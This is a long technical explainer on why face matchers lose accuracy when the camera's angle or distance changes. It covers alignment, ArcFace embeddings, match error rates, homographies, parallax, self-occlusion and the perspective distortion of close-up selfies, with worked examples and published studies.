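# Why face recognition fails when the camera's viewpoint changes

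## How a face matcher decides, and what it means for the verdict to flip

Face recognition software checks whether two photographs show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and surveillance systems to search camera feeds for people on a list. Its core is a face matcher, a program that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and reports a match if the two lists are similar enough.

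Face matchers do best when both photographs show the face from the front. They do worse when the photographs differ in viewpoint, which is the camera's position and direction relative to the face. A small experiment isolates the effect of viewpoint. When a matcher compares two copies of one image file, it gives the highest possible score and the verdict "same person". One copy is then re-rendered to show how the face would look from a camera somewhat to the side. The person, the expression and the day of the photograph are still the same, but the score drops, and if it drops far enough, the verdict becomes "different people".

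### From photograph to verdict

The order of the steps has hardly changed in more than a decade. In their 2014 paper on Facebook's *DeepFace* system, Taigman, Yang and colleagues listed four stages in the conventional pipeline: detect, align, represent, classify. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of the technology, gives nearly the same list and calls the architecture "remarkably stable".

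A detector first searches the image for faces and puts a box around each one. The detector or a second program then estimates the positions of a few landmarks, usually five: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against face matchers, the landmark positions from two common detectors differed by 3.24 pixels.

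The software next aligns each face to a standard position. It uses a template, a small square (commonly 112 × 112 pixels) with a fixed place for each landmark, and finds the shift, rotation and uniform scaling that bring the detected landmarks as close as possible to those places. A landmark $p$ moves to $aRp + b$, where $a$ is the scale, $R$ a rotation within the image plane and $b$ the shift. Adjusting these four numbers (one for scale, one for the angle, two for the shift) generally can't make all ten landmark coordinates match the template, so the software minimizes the total squared error.

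Mathematicians call this a similarity transform because it preserves shape, keeping every angle and every ratio of lengths in the picture the same. It can turn a leaning head upright. It can also bring a face photographed from the side to the right size and position, but the face will still be seen from the side. Taigman and colleagues pointed out this limit in 2014 and added a 3D step to get round it, but the five-point recipe has no such step.

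A neural network then takes the aligned crop and computes the embedding, typically a list of 512 numbers. The system scales this list to length 1, which makes it a direction, or if you like a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. To compare two images $x$ and $y$ with embeddings $f(x)$ and $f(y)$, the system takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(x,y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(y)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(y)\|}$$

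Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. According to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values shrinks to a crop of 12,544 pixels, then to an embedding of 512 numbers, and finally to this single score.

The threshold is the score at which the verdict changes from "different people" to "same person". People choose this value, and their choices differ a lot. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system for live camera feeds, returns a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, requires 0.72. Both use cosine similarity to compare embeddings from the same family of networks, so a pair that scores 0.5 could well be a match in the first system but not the second, though the scales may not agree exactly because the two networks may have had different training.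 *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold using 200 pairs of photographs, which is too few to show whether strangers match once in a thousand comparisons or once in a million.

### How the network learns its numbers

The network learns what the 512 numbers stand for from photographs labeled with names, without an engineer defining them. The standard training method is ArcFace, which both of those 2026 systems use and on which later models are based.

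Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, set up the training as a sorting task. One of their training sets held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. For each person $j$ the training process keeps a direction on the sphere, a kind of centre for that person's photographs, and for each image it computes the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and every centre. An ordinary sorting objective is more or less content once an image lies closer to its own person's centre than to anybody else's. ArcFace makes the task harder by adding a fixed angle $m$, the margin, to the angle with the correct centre $y$ before the comparison. The loss for one image, the quantity that training pushes down, is

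$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The constant $s$ sharpens the contrast between good and bad fits. Deng and colleagues set $s$ to 64 and the margin to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

Suppose an image lies 30 degrees from its own centre. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, but the loss adds 29 degrees and uses the cosine of 59 degrees, which is only 0.52. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards its centre long after it has been classified correctly. To offset the added angle, an image has to be about 29 degrees closer to its own centre than to any other, so the images form tight clusters with gaps between them. In the paper's training runs, the angle between an image and its own centre started around 90 degrees, as you'd expect from random directions, and ended around 30.

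After training, the engineers discard the centres and keep only the network that computes $f$, so the matcher can compare two people who were never in the training set. The formula has no term for the camera. The loss draws together images labelled with the same name, so it improves the matching of side views only to the extent that the training set includes them.

### Errors, and comparisons that never happen

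In everyday language, "match" can mean either that two photographs show the same person or that a computer has decided they do. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for biometric terms, uses "match" only for the decision. It calls two images of one person a mated pair, such as a traveller's passport photo and the picture a border gate takes of the same traveller. Images of two different people, such as the traveller and a cousin, are a non-mated pair. Whether a pair is mated is a fact known from some source other than the computer's decision. Older texts can mislead because, according to the trade news site Biometric Update, people also used "match" for what the standard calls "mated" and "comparison".

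With that distinction the two error rates are easy to state:

- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated pairs that score below the threshold. Example: the gate rejects a traveller who is holding their own passport.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated pairs that score at or above it. Example: a stranger unlocks your phone.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so neither rate means much without the other. For phones, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, considers it reasonable for a stranger to get in once in 10,000 tries and the owner to be locked out once in 100,000. Its public test of matchers is far stricter about strangers, with a default FMR of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that setting, a product that ranked 112th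 among more than 350 on border photographs had an FNMR of 0.0108, so it missed about 11 in every 1,000 mated pairs.

A system can also fail without making either error. In a failure to acquire, it gets no usable face and computes no embedding, for example because someone has turned so far away that the detector finds nothing. ISO/IEC define both the FMR and the FNMR over completed comparisons only, so a matcher that rejects difficult faces can have a lower FNMR than one that tries to match them. Suppose there are 1,000 mated pairs in which one face is at a steep angle. The detector finds no face in 100 of them, and 45 of the remaining 900 score below the threshold. The FNMR is then 5%, although 145 of the 1,000 pairs produced no match.

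### Yaw, pitch and roll

Three angles describe how a face is oriented towards the camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023), a NIST test of software that estimates these angles, follows the sign convention of the international standard for face images.

- Yaw is rotation to the left or right, and it is positive when the camera stands to the subject's right. Example: a pedestrian looks into a shop window while a camera further down the street films the side of their face.
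- Pitch is rotation up or down. It is positive when the camera is above the subject and more of the top of the head shows, and negative when it is below and more of the chin shows. Example: you glance down at a phone lying on the table and its camera looks up at you.
- Roll is rotation within the image plane, positive towards the subject's right shoulder. Example: someone holds the camera crooked.

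Yang and colleagues remark that zero pitch is less well defined than zero yaw or zero roll, so a few degrees of pitch in either direction may reflect only where zero was set.

Moving the camera and turning the head produce the same geometry, and the NIST test includes both. In one set of 6,267 images, the subjects kept still and the camera stood at various angles to the side; in another set of 11,338, the subjects turned their heads towards targets on the left or right. The lighting can differ, though, because turning the head under fixed lamps moves the shadows across the face, while moving the camera does not.

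Of the three angles, only roll is harmless, because alignment removes it. BSI (2022), Germany's federal office for information security, likewise reports in slides for its image-quality project that preprocessing corrects roll, and that good networks are "quite robust" to yaw and pitch below 20 degrees. This summary judgement has no error rate and doesn't cover steeper angles.

### What counts as a flip

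Let $x$ be an image and $T$ a re-rendering that changes the viewpoint and nothing else. Let $f$ stand for the whole route from image to embedding, including detection, alignment and the scaling to length 1, and let $t$ be the threshold. Since the embeddings have length 1, the score is simply their dot product. A flip occurs when

$$f(x)\cdot f(x) = 1 \ge t \qquad\text{but}\qquad f(x)\cdot f(T(x)) < t$$

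The equality on the left holds for any image the detector accepts, even a badly blurred face or a cartoon, because a vector of length 1 multiplied by itself in this way always gives 1. So a perfect score for two copies of one file doesn't show that the matcher can recognise the person, only that the software did the same calculation twice. Recognition is tested only when $T(x)$ is involved.

In terms of angles, a threshold of 0.72 corresponds to 44 degrees between the embeddings and a threshold of 0.35 to about 70. Starting from two identical files, the re-rendering has to swing the embedding further than that. (These are angles in the 512-dimensional space. Turning the camera by 44 degrees may swing the embedding by more or by less.)

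Most real comparisons start from two different photographs, $x$ and $y$. A flip then means that $f(x)\cdot f(y)$ reaches the threshold but $f(x)\cdot f(T(y))$ does not. Such pairs start with a similarity below 1, sometimes only just above the threshold, where a small drop is enough to flip the verdict. A new viewpoint may also flip the verdict the other way, by lifting a non-mated pair over the threshold and creating a false match. If the detector finds no face in the re-rendered image, there is no embedding to compare, and the outcome is a failure to acquire rather than a flip, though the person still isn't recognized.

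$x$ and $T(x)$ depict the same thing, but a program can give them different answers because their data differ. An image is a grid of numbers, and re-rendering fills each cell of the new grid from a different spot in the old one, usually by blending a few neighbouring pixels. An aligned colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers, and most of them differ after a change of viewpoint. The network receives only those numbers, with no record that both crops came from one file.

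Sliding the whole photograph ten pixels to the left changes nearly every number in the grid, but alignment undoes this almost completely. Flips come from changes that no shift, in-plane rotation or uniform scaling can reverse.

### A tilted picture or a turned head

"Re-rendered" can mean two different operations. The first treats the photograph as a flat sheet and tilts it, so a single formula, called a homography, gives the new position of every pixel. This happens when somebody photographs an identity card at a slant or points a camera at a face on a screen. Under the standard ISO/IEC vocabulary, a recording made from a photograph is a biometric capture, just like one made from a living person. Such captures also happen by accident. NIST (2021) found test images that included faces on T-shirts and in photographs on the wall behind the intended subject.

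The other operation builds a 3D model of the head, turns it, and renders it from the new angle. Parts of the face can now hide one another, as the nose hides the far cheek, and skin that the original photograph didn't capture comes into view. The same geometry occurs in everyday use when a camera high on a wall films people from above but the photograph on file shows them from the front. In that case, the new view comes from a second camera instead of a rendering.

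A flip is easier to define precisely for the flat sheet because, given the camera positions, $T(x)$ depends only on $x$. A single photograph of a head does not record depth, so the depth must come from another source. Taigman and colleagues used a generic head shape, the average of a collection of 3D scans, to generate a new view. *Pose Impact Estimation on Face Recognition using 3D-Aware Synthetic Data* (2023) used artificial faces from a generator that models 3D shape. Medical scans provide a measured shape, and *Development of a defacing algorithm* (2025), a study of patient privacy, ran a matcher on 70 pairs of faces from CT scans. The detector found all 140 faces.

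When a head rebuilt from one photograph fails to match the original, the mismatch may come from the new viewpoint, or from a guessed shape that belongs to a slightly different person.

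## What a new camera angle does to a flat photograph and to a solid head

A camera's view of a face changes when the camera turns on the spot or moves to a new position. One formula describes the effect of turning for any scene. A formula of the same kind describes the effect of moving when the camera is pointed at a flat photograph, but not when it is pointed at a solid head.

### The pinhole camera

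The simplest model of a camera is a dark box with a tiny hole in one side. Light travels in straight lines, so each spot on the back wall receives light from only one direction, and a picture forms there upside down. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a chapter of an online MIT textbook, explains why the hole matters. A bare sheet of paper held up in a lit room shows only a plain glow, because every spot on it gathers light from the window, the lamp and your face at once.

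Put the hole at the origin of a coordinate system, with $X$ pointing right, $Y$ down and $Z$ straight ahead into the scene. Textbooks usually draw the picture in front of the hole instead of behind it, which saves turning everything the right way up. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ then appears in the picture at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where $f$, the focal length, is the distance from the hole to the picture. Dividing by the depth $Z$ makes distant things small. Straight lines stay straight, but angles, lengths and parallels generally don't survive. The depth itself disappears as well. The points $(X, Y, Z)$ and $(2X, 2Y, 2Z)$ land on the same pixel, so a single picture fixes the direction in which a point lies but not how far away it is.

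Real cameras have lenses, which bend the light and distort the picture a little. Once software has corrected that distortion, the pinhole equations apply.

### Turning the camera on the spot

A security camera can swivel on its mount while its optical centre, the point where the pinhole would be, stays in place. The same rays of light still reach that centre, but at different angles to the picture. The camera therefore records the same surfaces as before, except for what enters or leaves at the edges of the frame. If the nose hid part of the cheek, it still hides the same part.

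*Manual panorama stitching from multiple views*, another chapter of the same book, shows why depth drops out of the calculation. A pixel at $(x, y)$ could come from any point along a ray, $(sx, sy, s)$, where the depth $s$ is unknown. Turning the camera multiplies this point by a rotation matrix $R$ and gives $s \cdot R(x, y, 1)$. The factor $s$ now multiplies all three coordinates, and it cancels when the camera divides by the third. The new position of the pixel therefore depends only on its old position and the rotation:

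$$p' \simeq K R K^{-1}\, p$$

Here $p$ is the pixel position written as $(x, y, 1)$, $K$ is a matrix that converts directions into pixels, and $\simeq$ means the two sides are equal after each is divided by its third number. The product $KRK^{-1}$ is a homography. It does not depend on the scene, so it works for a crowd as well as for a wall, and panorama software uses it to join photographs without measuring distances.

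A turn of this kind can still cause a face matcher slight trouble, because the face stretches as it moves from the middle of the picture towards the edge. At 20 degrees from the centre, it is about 13% larger in the outward direction and 6% larger in the perpendicular direction. Its proportions have therefore changed by about 6%, and alignment can't correct that. The same stretch widens the people at the ends of a wide-angle group photo. A better lens wouldn't help, because the stretch comes from projecting onto a flat picture.

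### Photographing a photograph

When a camera moves, where a point appears in the new image generally depends on how far away the point is. *Homographies*, a chapter from a computer vision textbook, describes two cases where these distances aren't needed: when the camera only rotates in place, and when the scene is flat, such as a printed photograph or a face on a screen.

A flat surface is an exception because a single equation, $n^\top X + d = 0$, holds for every point $X$ on it. When the camera moves, the point gets new coordinates $RX + t$. On the surface, $-n^\top X/d$ equals 1, so you can multiply $t$ by it without changing anything:

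$$RX + t \;=\; RX - t\,\frac{n^\top X}{d} \;=\; \left(R - \frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\right)X$$

One matrix now does all the work, and the depth cancels just as it did for the turning camera. With the conversion to and from pixels added, the homography is

$$H = K\left(R - \frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\right)K^{-1}$$

- $K$ holds the camera's own settings, namely its focal length in pixels and the pixel position of the picture's centre. $K^{-1}$ turns pixels into directions, and $K$ turns directions back into pixels.
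- $R$ is the 3×3 rotation between the two directions in which the camera points.
- $t$ is the shift between the two camera positions, given as three lengths along the axes of the second camera.
- $n$ is a direction at right angles to the photograph, pointing back towards the camera. The raised $\top$ lays it out as a row, so that $n^\top X$ is a dot product.
- $d$ is the distance from the first camera position to the plane of the photograph.

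*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this form in its proofs about image classifiers. Other texts, such as 3Dflow's *Elements of Computer Vision*, have a plus sign because they write the plane as $n^\top X = d$. If the camera only turns, $t$ is zero and the formula becomes $KRK^{-1}$. If $d$ is zero, the camera lies in the plane of the photograph and records it edge-on as a line, so the formula fails.

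To re-render a photograph this way, software uses $H^{-1}$ to find the point in the old image that corresponds to each new pixel, because mapping the old pixels forwards would leave gaps. Since $H$ has an inverse, a slanted view of a photograph loses sharpness but no part of the face. If the software can find the four corners of an identity card, it can flatten the card again, as scanning apps do with a page.

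The difference between flat and solid objects is reliable enough that *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) uses it to tell a display from a real scene. When the camera moves, everything on a display shifts according to a single homography (the mapping between two views of a plane), whereas real things can lie at several depths, so one homography may not fit them all. A mirror is also flat, but its reflection shifts like a scene viewed through an opening of the same shape, so a face in a mirror behaves like a solid head.

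### Alignment removes four numbers out of eight

A homography has nine entries but only eight free parameters, because the final division cancels any factor common to all nine. Four pairs of matching points give eight equations, which are just enough to determine the parameters if no three of the points lie on a line.

The alignment step in a face matcher adjusts four of a homography's eight parameters: a scale, an angle and two shifts. These four make up the similarity transform, which alignment can undo. METR4202's *Homogeneous Coordinates*, a robotics tutorial that reprints pages from Hartley and Zisserman's standard textbook, splits the homography into parts to show what the other four do. Two stretch the picture by different amounts in two perpendicular directions, which may run at any angle. Shapiro's *Geometric Transformations* describes their effect as changes in aspect ratio and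 shear. The last two make parallel lines converge, which is called keystone distortion.

If a face photo 100 mm wide is held 300 mm from the camera and turned 30 degrees about its vertical midline, one edge moves 25 mm closer, to 275 mm, and the other moves 25 mm away, to 325 mm. Apparent size is inversely proportional to depth, so the near edge appears 325/275 = 1.18 times as tall as the far edge, which is called the keystone effect. The nearer half of the face also takes up 54% of the photo's apparent width. From 3 metres, the edges would differ in height by less than 2%. At either distance, the turned photo appears about 87% as wide as it did face-on.

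Alignment doesn't use all eight parameters to remove the slant completely, because its only reference points are on the face itself. A homography can move any four points (again with no three in line) to any other four, so it could place anyone's eyes and mouth corners exactly on the template. That would remove the slant, but also much of what distinguishes one face from another. Five landmarks have ten coordinates. A similarity transform leaves six numbers to describe the pattern they form, while a homography leaves only two. Flattening an identity card avoids this problem because the corners of the card are the same for everyone.

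### Why a head is different

The nose tip, eyes and ears of a solid head lie at different depths, so moving the camera shifts them by different amounts in the picture. This effect is called parallax. *PIS3R* (2025), a paper on a method for joining photographs taken from widely separated positions, attributes parallax entirely to the camera's change of position, because rotating the camera in place shifts each pixel by an amount that doesn't depend on depth. Turning the head also produces parallax, because the camera then moves along an arc relative to the head.

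Suppose you treat the head as flat anyway and pick a plane through the eyes. 3Dflow gives the correction for a point that doesn't lie on that plane:

$$p' \simeq H p + \frac{a}{d\,Z}\,K t$$

Here $a$ is the distance of the point from the plane, $Z$ is its depth from the first camera, and the other symbols are the same as before. The second term is the parallax, which is zero if the camera only turns ($t = 0$) or if the point lies on the plane ($a = 0$). Neither condition holds for the nose tip when the camera changes position, and the further the nose sticks out, the larger the error of the flat model.

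No homography can absorb the extra term, because every homography keeps straight lines straight. In a front view, a point midway between the eyes, the tip of the nose and the middle of the chin all lie on one vertical line. When the head turns, the nose tip moves sideways much further than the other two points, so the three no longer lie on a straight line.

### The same 30 degrees on paper and on a head

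A calculation with round numbers shows how large the difference is. Take a face with eyes 64 mm apart and a nose tip 45 mm below the eye line and 35 mm in front of it. Let the camera be so far away that all parts of the face are at practically the same distance, which removes the keystone effect and the enlarged nose of a close-up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaceKit*, a toolkit that measures faces in photographs of people with rare genetic diseases, give the formula for this case. A point at distance $X$ from the midline that sticks out by $D$ in front of the plane of the face appears, after a turn by the angle $\theta$, at

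$$x = X\cos\theta + D\sin\theta$$

The first term narrows every part of the face by the same factor, and the second moves each point sideways in proportion to how far it sticks out.

For 30 degrees, the cosine is 0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The eyes move from 32 mm to 27.7 mm either side of the midline, so the face narrows to 87% of its original width. On a flat photo, the nose tip lies in the same plane as the eyes, so its depth $D$ is zero and it stays in the middle. On the head, $D$ is 35 mm, so the nose tip moves 17.5 mm sideways, which is 63% of the way from the midline to the eye on the far side.

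| | Eyes, from midline | Nose tip, from midline | Nose tip, below eye line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front view | 32 mm | 0 mm | 45 mm |
| Flat photo at 30° yaw | 27.7 mm | 0 mm | 45 mm |
| Solid head at 30° yaw | 27.7 mm | 17.5 mm | 45 mm |

If alignment fits just these three points to the front view, the remaining root-mean-square error is about 2.4 mm per point for the flat photo and 7.1 mm for the head. For the head, the best fit also rotates the crop by nearly 10 degrees, although the head isn't leaning. With the usual five landmarks, the mouth corners would keep the crop straighter, but the nose would still be in the wrong place.

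At larger angles, the features of a solid head change their left-to-right order in the image. When the head has turned by about 42 degrees, the nose tip appears directly below the far eye, and beyond that it appears further out than the eye. A flat photograph viewed at a slant can look very narrow, but its features stay in the same order.

Small angles also matter, partly because people don't notice them. Chen and colleagues ran their pose check on patient photographs that other researchers had already screened, under clinical supervision, as frontal portraits. The check rejected 106 of the 454 photographs in which it could place landmarks, because the head's yaw or pitch exceeded 15 degrees or its roll exceeded 10 degrees. At 15 degrees of yaw, the nose tip in the worked example is already 29% of the way to the far eye.

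### Undoing the turn, with and without depth

If you know the angle and how far each point sticks out, you can reverse the formula to recover the front view by subtracting $D\sin\theta$ and then dividing by $\cos\theta$. Chen and colleagues tested how much depth matters for this by comparing three sets of landmarks. The first was corrected only for roll. The second was also corrected for the angle as if the face were flat, with $D$ set to zero everywhere. The third used the depths of a standard face instead, taken from a fixed table with one value for each of 478 landmarks.

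On synthetic faces with 25 degrees of pitch, the landmark error without correction was 4.82% of the face's width across the cheekbones. The flat-face correction raised it slightly to 5.06%, while using the standard depths reduced it to 0.00%. When pitch and yaw were both 20 degrees, the error was 6.12% without correction, 5.81% with the flat-face correction and 0.35% with the standard depths.

Dividing by the cosine restores the height of the face, but it also magnifies the displacement caused by depth, so the correction can make things worse. In the example face, a pitch of 25 degrees displaces the nose tip by about 14.8 mm, and the division increases this to 16.3 mm.

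Chen and colleagues got their perfect score on synthetic faces, where they knew the true depth of every point. They turned each face and then turned it back. With the right depths, the second step cancels the first algebraically, so an error of zero confirms that the formula is correct and that depth was the missing information, but it doesn't show that one table of depths fits everybody.

On 4,559 real photographs of patients, the gain was much smaller. The researchers had no true front view for comparison, so they checked whether the facial measurements still varied with the angle of the head, which they shouldn't do after a good correction. The average correlation with pitch was 0.425 with roll correction only, 0.422 with the flat-face method and 0.303 with the standard depths. Even on these roughly frontal photographs, assuming a flat face barely reduced the correlation, and using a standard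 head shape removed only part of it.

Estimating the depths separately for each photograph lowered the correlation a little further, to 0.280, but measurements from different photographs of the same patient agreed less well than they had with no depth at all. This is probably because the software has to guess the depths from a single picture. As Chen and colleagues point out, its developers trained it to do this using only computer-generated faces.

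### Skin that the camera can no longer reach

So far every point on the face has stayed visible, but on a real head some points become hidden when the camera moves. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001), in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, separated this effect, called self-occlusion, from the stretching and foreshortening of parts of the face. Self-occlusion hides some parts of the face and uncovers others.

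As the head turns, the nose gradually hides more of the far side of the face. If the cheek were flat and the nose tip were 35 mm in front of it, then at 30 degrees of yaw the tip would hide the face only out to 20 mm from the midline, and the nose itself takes up most of that strip. At 60 degrees it would hide everything out to 61 mm, which is nearly the whole cheek at that height. The side of the face also curves, and any skin that points more than 90 degrees away from the camera disappears whether or not the nose is in front of it.

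Foreshortened skin is squeezed into fewer pixels, but software with a model of the head's shape can spread it out again. Hidden skin leaves no pixels, so a program that fills in a mole on the far cheek, a scar or the exact outline of the jaw on that side is guessing. Information is also missing when the photo on file shows the face from the front, because a front view from a distance doesn't record how far the nose sticks out. Two people whose noses project 30 mm and 35 mm could look identical in that view, yet at 30 degrees of yaw their nose tips would land 2.5 mm apart.

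Two photographs of a face can be compared only where they show the same skin. A front view and a full profile share about half the face, and a left and a right profile share almost none of it. Ding and Tao (2016), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, list this loss among the main reasons pose makes face recognition hard, along with the uneven shifting and warping of the parts that remain visible. They judge that the combined change is often greater than the difference between two people.

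Because faces are nearly symmetrical, the visible half can partly make up for the hidden one. If the left cheek is hidden, the right cheek is a good guide to its shape, and a mirror image of the visible half can replace the missing one. A system can also ignore the more hidden side and compare features from the other, as do two methods from 2011 and 2013 that Ding and Tao describe.

But the symmetry is only approximate. A mole on one cheek rarely has a matching one on the other, and some people's faces are visibly lopsided. Software can also mistake a turned head for a lopsided face. Chen and colleagues offer this as one explanation for a puzzling result in their asymmetry measurements.

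Symmetry also helps little when the camera moves up or down. The left and right halves of a face mirror each other, so yaw hides a feature on one side but leaves its counterpart in view, while pitch hides both. A camera high on a wall misses both sides of the underside of the chin, and no other part of the face is similar enough to replace it.

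## What camera distance does to the proportions of a face

Two photographs of a person looking straight into the camera can show the face with different proportions if the camera was closer for one of them, even though yaw, pitch and roll are zero in both. The nose is closer to the camera than the ears are, and this difference in depth affects the proportions more at short range.

### Why the nose grows faster than the ears

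In the pinhole equations, the camera magnifies a part of the face at depth $Z$ by $f/Z$. For a nose tip at depth $Z_n$ and ears at depth $Z_e$, the two magnifications have the ratio

$$\frac{f/Z_n}{f/Z_e} = \frac{Z_e}{Z_n}$$

The focal length $f$ cancels, so only the distances matter. Suppose the ears are 13 cm behind the nose tip. A camera 30 cm from the nose is then 43 cm from the ears, so it magnifies the nose 43/30 ≈ 1.43 times as much as the ears.

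| Camera to nose tip | Camera to ears | Extra magnification of the nose |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 43 cm | 43% |
| 60 cm | 73 cm | 22% |
| 1 m | 1.13 m | 13% |
| 2 m | 2.13 m | 6.5% |
| 4 m | 4.13 m | 3.3% |

Doubling the focal length doubles the size of everything in the picture, as a larger print would, so the proportions of the face stay the same. People blame wide-angle lenses for big noses because they use these lenses close up, where they can fit a whole face into the frame. *An End-to-End Depth-Based Pipeline for Selfie Image Rectification* (Alhawwary, Mustaniemi and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual selfie distance at 20 to 80 cm. The software it describes estimates the depth of each part of the face, then computes the picture that a camera further back with a longer focal length would have taken. The added distance changes the proportions, while the longer focal length keeps the face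 the same size.

Alignment can't correct the proportions, because it applies a single scale to the whole face. The example face from the previous section has eyes 64 mm apart and a nose tip 45 mm below them and 35 mm in front. If you photograph it from 30 cm and scale the picture so that the eyes are 64 mm apart, the nose tip appears 50 mm below the eye line, and the ears are only 78% as far apart as in a very distant view. The best alignment of the eyes and nose tip leaves an error of about 1.8 mm per point, compared with 7.1 mm for a head turned 30 degrees. The change is fairly mild by that measure, but it is largest at the sides of the head, where the five-point recipe has no landmarks.

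A close camera also captures less of the head, which is why ears can disappear from selfies. If the head were a ball 18 cm across, a camera 30 cm from the surface would capture 38% of it, and a camera 2 m away 48%.

Camera distance doesn't change the proportions of a face in a flat photograph held square to the camera. Every point on the print has the same depth, so moving closer enlarges the whole face equally, and alignment removes the difference in size. The print keeps the perspective of the original shot, so a printed selfie has the proportions of a selfie from any distance.

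### One face at two distances, two faces at one distance

In *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?*, Bas and Smith (2019) compared the effect of camera distance on a face's proportions with the differences between people's faces. They used the Caltech Multi-Distance Portraits, which show 53 people, each photographed from seven distances, with 55 landmarks placed by hand on every face. To compare two faces, they shifted, rotated and scaled one set of landmarks to fit the other, then measured the average remaining gap as a percentage of the distance between the eyes.

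The average gap between photographs of the same person at 61 cm and 488 cm was 3.11% of the distance between the eyes, or about 2 mm on a face with eyes 64 mm apart. Bas and Smith then searched for each person's closest look-alike at the same distance. The average gap between look-alikes was slightly smaller, at 2.86% at 61 cm and 2.83% at 488 cm.

This comparison is easy to overstate. The look-alike is the best match among 52 other people, and a randomly chosen stranger would usually fit worse. The differences are also small compared with the measurement error. Earlier work cited by Bas and Smith found that two people marking the same photograph typically disagree by about 3%. Still, changing the distance moved the landmarks about as much as replacing a person with their closest look-alike in a group of 53. Bas and Smith expect the effect to grow in a larger group, where closer look-alikes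 are available.

They also showed that landmarks alone can't separate the shape of a head from its distance to the camera. They took ten 3D scans of real heads, computed where 70 landmarks would appear in a photograph, and fitted a statistical model of head shape to those positions. For heads 30 cm from the camera, a fit with the correct distance left a landmark error of 0.21% and missed the true surface by 7.2 mm on average. When they set the distance to 120 cm, the landmark error rose only to 0.26%, but the surface error rose to 13.1 mm. The fit had found a differently shaped head whose landmarks appear in nearly the same places from further away. The survey *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith and colleagues, 2019) names this ambiguity between shape and camera as one reason why recovering a head from a photograph is so hard.

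The main limit of these results is that they use the positions of landmarks and ignore texture, such as moles, eyebrows and the pattern of the skin. But Bas and Smith also ran a 2017 neural network that estimates head shape from the whole image on the nearest and furthest photographs of the 53 people. For most people, the most similar head shape belonged to somebody else.

They then used the network's shape numbers to recognise people across the two distances. Two photographs of the same person scored higher than two of different people 86.6% of the time. Their own landmark method reached 89.2% when they supplied the camera distance and 69.0% when they didn't. The experiments are strong evidence against identifying people by measuring the distances between their features, as some forensic examiners have done. But they don't show how often a face matcher fails, because this network reduces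 a photograph to a head shape, while a face matcher can also encode details such as a mole or an eyebrow in its embedding.

### What happens to a matcher

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perspective Undistortion of Portraits*, tested OpenFace, an open-source face matcher from 2016, on images rendered from 3D face scans. They used 6,976 pairs of images showing the same person and 6,980 pairs showing different people. In each pair, one image showed a face from close up and the other showed a face from 1.6 m, as when somebody compares a selfie with a photograph on file.

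OpenFace classified 91.4% of the pairs correctly. Zhao and colleagues corrected the close-up images with a chain of neural networks. The first estimates the camera distance, the next moves each pixel to where it would appear from 1.6 m, and the last fills in parts missing from the close-up, such as the ears. The correction raised accuracy to 94.7% and reduced the number of errors from about 1,200 to about 740.

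The improvement shows that perspective caused some of the errors, but we can't tell what share because Zhao and colleagues report no result for pairs in which both images were rendered from 1.6 m. Accuracy also combines false matches and false non-matches in one figure, and when half the test pairs show the same person and half show different people, it is a poor guide to how a system would perform if set to accept one stranger in a million.

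In a separate test on 6,539 close-up renderings, a landmark detector found no usable landmarks in 9.0% of the raw images, but it succeeded on all of them after correction. In a face matcher, such a case would be a failure to acquire.

*Face verification robustness & camera-subject distance* (2018) reports a less worrying result, stating in its subtitle that distance "marginally affects automatic face verification". The study began when the international working group for travel documents asked whether this kind of distortion affects accuracy. The two findings can both be right, because the distortion depends heavily on how close the camera is. Moving the camera from 2 m to 1 m makes the nose 6% larger relative to the ears, while moving it from 2 m to 30 cm makes the nose 35% larger.

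Both studies are old by the standards of the field, and a repeat of the selfie test with a current matcher is hard to find. Newer work tends to study more distant cameras. *Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances* (2025) compared only the region around the eyes, in photographs taken from up to 8 m. The best single network's equal error rate (the error at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are the same) stayed below 2% even when the camera distances of the two photographs differed by 4 m. This result is reassuring about distant cameras but has little bearing on selfies, because perspective hardly changes at that range. The nose is magnified 3.3% more than the ears at 4 m and 1.6% more at 8 m.

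### People make the same mistake

Noyes and Jenkins (2017), in *Camera-to-subject distance affects face configuration and perceived identity*, photographed 18 students with the same phone from 0.32 m and 2.70 m, in two sessions a week apart. They scaled all the pictures to the same distance between the eyes and measured the faces. In the photographs taken from 2.70 m, the gaps between nose and mouth were larger, but the gaps between the eyes and the edge of the nose were practically the same, so no single rescaling could make the proportions match.

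They then showed 144 pairs of these photographs, for five seconds each, to 23 students who had never seen the people in them. The two pictures in a pair were always taken in different weeks, and pairs of different people showed people who looked alike. Viewers correctly said "same" for 97% of the same-person pairs taken from the same distance, but for only 69% of those taken from different distances.

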